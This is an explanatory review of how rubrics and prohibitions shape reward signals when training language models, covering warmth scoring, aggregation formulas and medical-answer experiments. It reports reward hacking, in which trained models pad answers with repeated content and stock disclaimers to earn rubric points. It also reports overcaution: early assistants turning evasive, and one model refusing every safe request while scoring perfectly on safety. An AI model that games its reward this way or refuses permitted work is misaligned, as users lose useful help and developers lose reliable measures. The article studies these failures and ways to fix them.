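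Bai and colleagues got better results by rewriting some principles to also discourage preachy or overreactive responses, which put a prohibition inside the comparison. Using many principles also made the reward model more robust than using one. When the grader reasoned step by step before choosing, it became nearly certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This keeps the target difference between two responses' reward scores to at most about 0.41.

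In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a reward model on one broad principle, "do what's best for humanity", worded in nine ways. They tested it on pairs of answers in which one expressed a worrying trait, such as a desire for power or survival. On many of these pairs, it did nearly as well as a model trained on principles written for the specific traits. It was also better at recognizing ordinary harmful responses than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm, although none of the nine wordings mentions insults or crime.

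The broad principle worked less well where its implications were unclear. When one answer insisted on the AI's right to an identity of its own, the reward model rated the other answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to what is good for humanity. The principle alone also wasn't enough to make a chatbot helpful. A chatbot trained only on it became evasive after about 250 steps and began sending users to human experts. One that also learned from human judgments of helpfulness was nearly as helpful and harmless as a standard model.

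For subtle traits, the method worked only with the largest model Kundu and colleagues tried, which had 175 billion parameters. That limit matters much less now because today's graders are much more capable. The researchers also acknowledge a limitation that still applies. A model has to interpret a broad principle for itself, and its interpretation depends on its training data in ways nobody can easily inspect. "Choose the warmer reply" has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the grader's idea of warmth may suit some cultures and not others.

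### Putting warmth on a scale

Scales let a grader judge one reply at a time and still record how empathetic or helpful it is. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) uses a five-point scale for empathy. A reply gets the top score if it recognizes both stated and implied emotions, reflects the source of the distress, and keeps "a consistently warm and non-judgmental tone". These descriptions help, but they define empathy partly through other vague qualities, such as warmth. *EthicMind* (2026) uses a ten-point scale and gives more specific guidance on formulaic replies. A score of 5 or 6 means acceptable but minimal empathy, and "Polite acknowledgment alone does not justify 7+." A grader that followed this instruction would rank a specific reply above a formulaic one, which a yes-or-no check for acknowledged feelings can't do.

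Graders don't need to agree on exactly what a 7 means, because adding a point to every reply's score cancels out in training. The order of the replies and the gaps between their scores matter more. A coarse scale may lose both, because four decent replies could all get a 7, while a very fine scale encourages the grader to make distinctions it can't make consistently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) compromises by giving replies no credit, half credit or full credit on vague criteria. *Autorubric* (2026), a software toolkit for rubric grading, also uses a small number of defined levels instead of continuous scores.

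The levels can also vary with the task. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for training models to write, gives every prompt its own dimensions, each with descriptions of what different score ranges mean. It separates required properties from optional choices of style, so two very different pieces can both score well. The model being trained sees the rubric before it writes.

Researchers have also measured warmth without any written criteria. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a measure called SocioT Warmth, which compares how likely a small language model, GPT-2, finds a text in two kinds of setting:

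warmth = log p(text | "My friend said") − log p(text | "The stranger said").

The full measure uses several warm speakers, including a lover and a mentor, and several cold ones, including an enemy and an examiner. It gives the same text a similar score each time and needs no cutoff. But it measures whether a text sounds like something a friend would say, and a polite email to a tutor probably doesn't. So a reply that includes the email could get a lower warmth score, even though the student asked for it.

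Different measures agree fairly well about large changes in warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) applied six automatic measures of empathy to three families of models. Each family had an original model, a version trained on explicitly warm examples, and a version trained by another method, which the paper calls adaptive. The warm version scored highest in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The measures agreed less about the adaptive version, which in one family scored higher than the original on only one of the six measures. A developer who relied on a single measure could reach the wrong conclusion about a modest change. A warmth score alone also can't show whether warmth itself makes models less reliable, which researchers dispute.

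### Earning credit or losing points

Once a rubric includes faults as well as good features, its author has to decide how the faults affect the score. Let P be the total points available for good features and M the points that a response earns. Let N be the total points attached to faults and F the points for the faults that the response commits. Under one convention, a response earns credit for every fault it avoids:

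score = (M + N − F) / (P + N).

Gunjal and colleagues use this convention, wording pitfalls as things to avoid, such as "The response avoids misinformation." Under the other convention, the grader deducts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone:

score = (M − F) / P, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as the standard formula, and *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also measures the reward against the total positive weight.

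Suppose the student's rubric gives 5 points for a usable email, 3 for the deadline and 2 for acknowledging the student's feelings. It deducts 5 points for insulting the student, 3 for inventing an excuse for the failed exam and 2 for lecturing. P and N are then both 10.

| Reply | M | F | Credit for avoiding faults | Deduction for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
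| The same, with a lecture | 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nothing but an insult | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |

It looks alarming that an empty reply earns half the available credit under the first convention. In training this matters less than it seems, because the first score can be rewritten as

N / (P + N) + P / (P + N) × (M − F) / P.

The first term is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the average reward removes it. The factor P / (P + N) only shrinks the differences, here by half. Many algorithms, including the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, also rescale the rewards within each group of responses, which cancels the factor. Training with either convention then has the same effect until the limits take effect. When they do, the deduction formula scores both the empty reply and the insult 0, so training can't teach the model that the insult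 is worse.

Shen and colleagues make a similar point. They use only positive weights because a rubric writer can reword any negative criterion as a positive one. The arithmetic works only if the grader gives matching verdicts for both wordings and the wording fits the scoring formula. Two pitfalls that Gunjal and colleagues print as examples show how easily the wording can fail to fit. Both carry a weight of −1, but the medical one describes a fault, that the response "does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too quickly, while the chemistry one describes avoiding a fault, that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Whether the formula subtracts points when a criterion is met or when it is not, a grader that took both literally would penalize the right responses for one and the wrong responses for the other.

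### Adding up verdicts or judging the whole

The formulas above add up separate verdicts, which researchers call explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole list of criteria and gives the response one overall score. Implicit aggregation performed better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, though they note that separate weights give a developer more control and are easier to interpret.

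When verdicts on separate criteria are added together, equal weights may not have equal effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines rewards based on the grader's probability that each criterion is met, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose meeting the deadline criterion raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.95, while being warm raises it only from 0.45 to 0.65, because the grader is less sure what warmth is. The deadline then adds 0.90 to the reward and warmth adds 0.20, although the rubric's author gave them the same weight. If graders are generally less confident about vague criteria, this kind of scoring would give precise criteria more influence.

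*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest comparison of the two methods in training. Its researchers trained small models on medical questions with identically worded criteria, changing only whether the grader summed its verdicts on the criteria or gave an overall score. They then tested the models on HealthBench criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training. The model trained on summed verdicts scored 26.0, and the one trained on overall scores scored 36.7. On the other HealthBench criteria, they scored 32.1 and 34.9 respectively. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the consensus criteria, so training lowered that score under both methods, but by less with overall scores. On science questions, where the criteria were more substantial, using overall scores helped much less.

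*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to point the other way. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried several ways of weighting and grouping them, and found little difference in how accurately a grader judged responses. But it didn't compare adding up verdicts with judging the whole response, and it didn't train a model on the results. Two formulas can rank a fixed set of responses almost identically and still produce different results in training, when the model starts to write responses that one of them overvalues.

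### Can explicit criteria be corrected?

Defenders of rubrics can argue that people can at least read a list of criteria, even if it never fully captures warmth. Shan and Shao describe rubrics as splitting an evaluation into "interpretable, auditable components". Viswanathan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, their grader gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With checklist questions about whether the text was in Spanish and accurately translated, it gave them 95.2 and 0. If the garbled answer had passed the checklist, a developer could have seen which question the grader got wrong.

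Explicit rules are also easier to change. Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement when models started writing overviews instead of answers, and Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles when Anthropic's model became too effusive. Neither fix required new human judgments. Overall scores and comparisons lose some of this advantage, because a developer can read the instructions but can't see how much each one affected the result.

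The defense is strongest for short lists, because nobody will read 130,000 checklists. Even reading a criterion doesn't show which good responses it excludes. The practical reply fails "Acknowledges the student's feelings," for example, though the criterion looks reasonable. A developer could find such cases by asking people to choose the warmest of several replies, then reading the chosen replies that scored low on the rubric.

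## What happens when most of the reward is for including things?

When most of a rubric's points are for including things, training tends to make responses longer and more complete, but not necessarily better. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments. Their weak grader gave many unearned points. Their strong grader gave far fewer, but the model trained with it still got worse in several respects, which suggests a problem in the rubrics themselves.

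### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's responses to 500 medical prompts before training and at the end of the strong-grader run. Their panel of three leading models judged each pair both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

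| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. All three graders rated completeness higher and overall quality lower. In a comparison of all four main runs, the overall rating fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

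The instructions for judging without a rubric required graders to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it was not neutral here, because the trained model's responses had changed in much the way it penalizes. A grader with other priorities might have been more forgiving.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on rubrics in four domains and had two graders choose between trained and untrained responses without seeing a rubric. Both graders preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in about 99% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete and more repetitive, and the completeness outweighed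 the extra length only in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments. The claim that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore much better supported for medicine than in general.

### What the points were for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which a response meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%. The model couldn't classify the rest.

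| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style of communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
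| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No breach of a stated limit | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because a model can add nearly the same sentence about seeing a doctor to almost any medical answer. The presence-based group contains few open-ended aims such as helpfulness, and most of its weight is on specific requirements such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." The rubrics that produced these padded answers therefore consisted mostly of precise, positively worded rules.

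The result depends partly on how Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria. They count "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" as absence-based, but the criterion could have been written as "The answer is medically accurate", and the grader would have had to make the same check. The 2-point average decline on absence-based criteria combines a gain of about 3 points on criteria about errors with a drop of about 6 on criteria about limits. If correctness counted as something a response should have, absence-based criteria would carry only 5.0% of the weight, and the decline on them would be 6 points. Under either sorting, most of the weight is on criteria that reward including things.

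The trained model met slightly more of the criteria about errors, but its ratings for correctness fell. This is probably because the ratings depended on how many errors a response contained, whereas a response with one false claim fails a yes-or-no criterion just as a response with six does.

### Why padding pays

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics reward added content more than they penalize errors and padding because rubric authors can't list every fault in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about how the milky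 substance dissolves in acid.

An invented example shows how this favors longer answers. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5 points, and a 20% chance of introducing an error that breaks a 4-point rule against false statements. On average, the paragraph gains 1.5 points and loses 0.8, for a net gain of 0.7. If the response already contains an error, the rule is already broken, so a second error loses no more points and the average gain is the full 1.5. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, the original model met only 36% of the criteria about errors, so responses that already contained an error were probably common.

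As this predicts, the model's responses grew longer with training, from an average of 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared responses to the same prompt at eight stages of training. Responses that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria a response met (−0.01). This suggests that the model made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

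Rezaei and colleagues' results fit this account. When they trained the same small model on human-written rubrics, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. On the length-adjusted version of the test, it went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so the longer answers may explain the whole gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics and train again. They also repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and presence-based ones 76.1%. There the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which they consider consistent with the more balanced rubrics. That inference is weak, because they tested the same trained model without retraining it on HealthBench's rubrics, and the graders who gave the ratings never saw a rubric. The smaller drop must have come from something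 else, such as the kind of question.

### Heavier penalties and broader prohibitions

If rubrics give too little weight to what a response should avoid, an obvious remedy is to increase that weight. Ryu and colleagues tried this and several alternatives in October 2026. For each, they trained the same small model on the same medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare the trained version with the untrained model. In the table, coverage is the share of the rubric's weight that responses earned, and precision is the share of their sentences that were both necessary and correct.

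| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | — | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

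One answer from the model trained on the standard rubric illustrates these lengths. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered again under a new heading. It repeated this until it had described the same antihistamines several times.

To give the absence-based criteria more weight, the researchers told the grader to reweight each one so that a violation would lower the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it. The win rate rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%, and the responses stayed about as long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found no benefit from a different reweighting, which tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting, and penalized needless medical tests.

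A higher weight can't help when every response to a prompt breaks the rule, because the larger penalty lowers all the rewards equally and so has no effect on training. A higher weight also can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. Both problems are likely with long, padded answers.

The two general criteria were meant to close such gaps. One requires every part of the response to be needed, and the other requires every claim to be correct and supported. Together they prohibit nearly everything that went wrong, but the win rate was only 4.3%. The model even met fewer of the rubrics' original absence-based criteria (34.0%) than with the standard reward (37.2%) or before training (40.4%). The problem is probably the same as with the rule against errors. A 9,000-character answer almost certainly contains an unnecessary sentence, so it fails the first criterion. Removing half the padding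 earns nothing because the answer still fails.

A general criterion worked better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers added one that required responses to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The model's score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the paper calls appropriateness, rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The new criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight, which may have helped. The grader applied it badly. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the grader had failed and judged 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. A vague rule can evidently improve training even when many of the verdicts on it are wrong, although this one seems to have worked mostly by discouraging length.

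### Checking every sentence

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, penalizes each bad sentence instead of failing the whole response once. The grader first checks how much of the rubric the response covers. It then judges whether each sentence is factually correct and whether it is necessary, using the system of shared credit that penalizes sentences for repeating one another. If R is coverage and P is the share of sentences that pass both checks, the reward is

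F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of P and R, and a larger β gives more influence to coverage. Three invented responses show how the formula works:

| Response | R | P | Simple average | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences, 8 necessary and correct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 10 sentences, 8 necessary and correct | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 sentence, necessary and correct | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

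A standard rubric would score the 20-sentence response higher because it covers slightly more. FORK scores the 10-sentence one higher, and cutting any useless sentence from the longer response would raise its reward. Even with β = 1.25, the 20-sentence response scores 0.58 and the 10-sentence one scores 0.74.

The last row shows why the researchers didn't average the two measures. With an average, a model could earn a fair reward by writing one safe sentence. The model they trained on the average had slightly higher precision than the one trained on F₁, but its coverage was 26.2%, compared with 32.5%.

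FORK reached a 68.0% win rate while keeping most of the standard rubric's gain in coverage. With β = 1.25, coverage reached 35.8%, about the same as with the standard reward, and responses were less than half as long. That version also met more absence-based criteria than the untrained model (42.9% compared with 40.4%), which none of the coverage rewards in that comparison did. On science questions, the win rate rose less, from 38.6% with the standard reward to 61.5%.

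In another of Ryu and colleagues' experiments, the grader judged directly whether each sentence was correct and necessary, without the system of shared credit. These are essentially the same two general criteria that had produced a win rate of 4.3%, but applying them to each sentence produced 44.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the formula for combining the scores also changed. Still, it suggests that the general prohibitions failed the first time because of how the reward counted violations, not because they were too vague to use.

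More specific prohibitions did worse. When a model wrote criteria for the faults likely to occur with each prompt, and the researchers used those to judge the sentences, the win rate was 20.7%. When the model rewrote the criteria at every step of training, the win rate was 14.3%. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific prohibitions than about a general one, but agreement isn't enough if the specific rules miss most of the faults.

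A developer may not need to check every sentence. The overall preference reward, where the grader simply compared each new response with one from the untrained model, had a win rate of 65.4%. FORK's clearest advantage over it was in coverage. Under different judging instructions, the preference reward did slightly better than FORK on HealthBench, 89.4% to 88.6%.

FORK also depends heavily on the rubric, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it contributes to one of the criteria. Suppose the student's rubric has criteria for a usable email and the resit deadline but none for kindness. The sentence "You don't have to explain the result to ask for a meeting" then earns no credit and lowers precision. FORK therefore trains the model to leave out good content that the rubric's author forgot to list, while a standard rubric would only fail to reward it.

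### Canceling credit instead of deducting points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the way rubrics add up points more than what they leave out. When a reward is a sum, a response can make up for missing the most important advice by including several easier things. The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Under the standard reward, naming another relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference.

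Their method, ProRubric (September 2026), sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it and doesn't trigger its failure clause, a sentence describing something that makes the whole group fail. One prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

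| Group | Points | The group fails if the response, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | doesn't outline the tests |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

In the original rubric, listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points and mentioning whiplash is worth 7. A response that left out the warning signs could make up 7 of those points by mentioning whiplash and the rest by naming one more possible cause. Under ProRubric, a response that treats the accident as non-urgent loses all 59 points for recognizing an emergency, and nothing else in that group can make up for them.

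Grouping also reduces the reward for isolated fragments. If training raises the chance of meeting a 10-point criterion from 50% to 100%, an ordinary sum rises by 5 points on average, whatever happens to the other criteria. If that criterion is grouped with two others worth 10 points each, the average gain is 15 points when the response is certain to meet the other two, but only 0.15 when the chance of meeting each is 10% and the chances are independent.

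ProRubric improved the model's appropriateness without reducing its coverage, although the untrained model remained well ahead on appropriateness.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Standard sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Standard sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
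| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with the general criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The failure clauses themselves contributed little. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. They did increase the penalties for specific faults. In the test on edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 when the researchers grouped the original criteria without failure clauses. Most of the benefit came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Replacing the sum of criterion scores with one overall score worked equally well for appropriateness and needed no grouping.

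These results weaken Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation but don't replace it. Changing only how the points were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria can't fully explain the loss. But adding one missing criterion to the ordinary sum recovered almost as much, and doing both helped more than either alone. With both changes, the model was still 11 points below its starting score. ProRubric still adds points across its groups, and the model's responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

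The highest appropriateness score in the paper, 66.3, came from using rubrics without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model to imitate responses that had each scored best out of six on a rubric. It scored well above the untrained model on appropriateness and had about the same coverage as ProRubric. But a larger model trained this way lost 12 points on a difficult science test, while ProRubric gained 7. The same sort of rubric seems to do less harm when it is used to select from finished responses than when a model can keep adjusting its writing to earn more points.

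### Rubrics that change during training

Another approach is to add criteria as the model develops new faults. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, a language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per prompt. Some of these are prohibitions that few rubric writers would have anticipated, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

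On AlpacaEval, OnlineRubrics raised the win rate to 55.0%, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. Adding the same general requirement to every rubric lowered the win rate to 44.4%. Comparing pairs of responses worked better than looking for faults in one response at a time, which gave a win rate of 48.1%. After adjustment for length, however, OnlineRubrics improved on the fixed rubrics by only 2.4 points.

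OnlineRubrics did much less to prevent padding in Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment. The responses of the model trained with it averaged 8,736 characters and beat the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time. Its coverage was the highest of any method they tested, at 38.7%, but it met slightly fewer absence-based criteria than the model trained on the standard rubric. The new criteria apparently gave the model more things to include without making it much more selective.

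In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train a research assistant that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At each step, a language model reads several of the assistant's responses and the sources the assistant found, then writes positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for faults. One such fault was copying passages word for word from sources, which can raise the score for accurate citation without improving the answer. Nobody has to predict this fault, because the model writes the criterion after the assistant has started copying.

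The assistant's average score on four tests rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this stage of training. The increase reflects all of the reinforcement learning, including separate rewards for searching and citation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rubrics. All four tests are also scored with rubrics, so they might not detect the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

To keep the list of added criteria short, Shao and colleagues drop any on which all the responses get the same score, and keep those on which scores vary most. This saves effort, because a criterion that doesn't separate the responses can't affect training at that step. But it also means that they drop a prohibition once every response obeys it. For example, when no response copies from its sources, the criterion against copying is removed. If copying returns, it isn't penalized until the language model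 detects it and writes the criterion again.

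## What happens when most of the reward is for avoiding violations?

When most of the reward is for avoiding violations, a model can score well by saying little. Some early chatbots trained to be harmless became evasive, and one of OpenAI's models refused every safe request in a test. Developers now often reward models for giving safe help as well as for avoiding violations, but in 2026 some leading models still refuse legitimate requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

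### What an empty response scores

Suppose the rubric for the student's email gives 5 points for a usable draft and 3 for the resit deadline, and assigns 2 points each to two faults, insulting the student and lecturing. If responses earn points for avoiding faults, an empty response scores 4 out of 12, or 0.33. If the grader only deducts points for faults, an empty response scores 0 out of 8. Training still favors a good email with no faults, which scores 1 under both methods.

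When a model is likely to fail, it can score higher by staying silent. Suppose a much harder request has a rubric with the same point values. An honest attempt has a 20% chance of earning each of the two positive items and a 50% chance of committing each fault, all independently. On average, the attempt earns 1.6 points and loses 2, so it scores 0.4 points lower than silence.

| Scoring | Average score of an attempt | Score of an empty response |
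|---|---|---|
| Credit for avoided faults | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Deductions, negative scores allowed | −0.05 | 0 |
| Deductions, negative scores raised to 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The first two methods favor the empty response. The third favors the attempt, because no response can score lower than an empty one.

If the rubric contains only the two prohibitions, an empty response earns the maximum 4 points. Even a model that never tries an empty response will learn to be brief. If each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking a rule, a 20-sentence reply has a 67% chance of breaking none, and a two-sentence reply has a 96% chance. The pressure to be brief disappears once no responses break the rules, so Cheng's claim that prohibitions converge on acceptable responses is most plausible for a model that seldom breaks them.

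In practice, the closest a chatbot comes to a blank reply is a stock refusal. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that always answers "I can't answer that" would be perfectly harmless but not very useful.

### Evasive assistants

Anthropic's early assistants had this problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

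Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had trained the models too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Collecting more of the same data would not easily have fixed this, because workers had been choosing the *more harmful* of two responses. A reward model probably learns more from such choices about bad replies than about what makes an excellent reply to a sensitive question. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

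Bai and colleagues add that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and that one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They trace this to the workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests even though no written rule called for evasiveness.

Constitutional AI instead aimed for a model that would still decline to help with unethical requests but would always engage with the user and explain its objection. Before the comparison stage, the model criticized and rewrote its own harmful responses, then learned from the rewritten versions, which showed it how to respond harmlessly without going silent. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The first response recommends an app, while the rewritten one explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.

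Bai and colleagues also changed the instructions for the workers who judged the results, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The published harmlessness scores therefore partly measure engagement, and an evasive model would probably have scored higher under instructions that mentioned only harm.

### The model that refused everything

OpenAI's human-data model refused about 15% of safe requests in the company's comparison with rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues report that the first version of the model had refused every safe prompt in their evaluation set. That version also got a perfect safety score, because the score measured only whether responses contained disallowed content.

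The cause was an imbalance in the human judgments. For each prompt, annotators collected four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. A good refusal got the top rating when the model should refuse, but a refusal belonged near the bottom when the model should answer. The reward model could learn the latter only if one of the four responses to a safe prompt was a refusal. OpenAI had asked annotators for diverse responses without specifying how many safe prompts should include a refusal, and only about a third of them included one.

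Suppose there are 300 unsafe prompts and 300 safe ones. In the reward model's training data, a refusal wins on all 300 unsafe prompts but loses on only 100 of the safe ones, which is the three-to-one ratio that Mu and colleagues found. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, and the chatbot exploited this error. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that may have been enough because the other 99% contained few refusals that could correct the error.

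To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The reward model's training data then included a losing refusal for every safe prompt, and the next chatbot no longer refused everything.

This failure came from comparison data, and a direct rule against refusing safe requests helps to prevent it. OpenAI's rule-based reward penalizes the model for every such refusal, even if nobody has collected an example of that mistake. The researchers didn't test the rules on the reward model that had caused total refusal. When they added the rules to the repaired reward model, a smaller chatbot's over-refusals fell by 16%, but the share of responses without disallowed content also fell, from 99% to 96%.

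"Do not refuse a safe request" is a prohibition that protects helpfulness. It is fairly easy to check, because a refusal is usually obvious once the developer has decided which requests are safe.

Rules can still produce too many refusals if the grader is poor. When Mu and colleagues varied the size of the grader, the chatbot's safety stayed about the same, but the chatbot refused fewer safe requests as the grader improved. With small graders, the chatbot seemed to learn mainly to refuse. Changing the ratio of training prompts it should refuse to those it should answer also traded safety against over-refusal.

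### Rewarding safe help

Training a model to refuse certain requests makes its behavior depend heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the request like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the request began with "Tell me how to".

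A refusal also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response is safe. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper on training with separate measures of helpfulness and harm, quotes an early version of its model's response to a question about the ideal murder weapon. The response contains a refusal, then a discussion of suitable knives and guns, then another refusal.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the response instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. With invented scores, four responses to the pyrotechnics question might compare as follows:

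| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General overview within the policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns little reward. GPT-5's response to the engineering version resembled the second row. The model declined to give the specifications, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit model without numbers. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

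OpenAI's automated graders judged GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI's matched pair is a fairer test. In that pair, the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, general safety information 2 and useful alternatives 3, so most of the gain probably came from better refusals.

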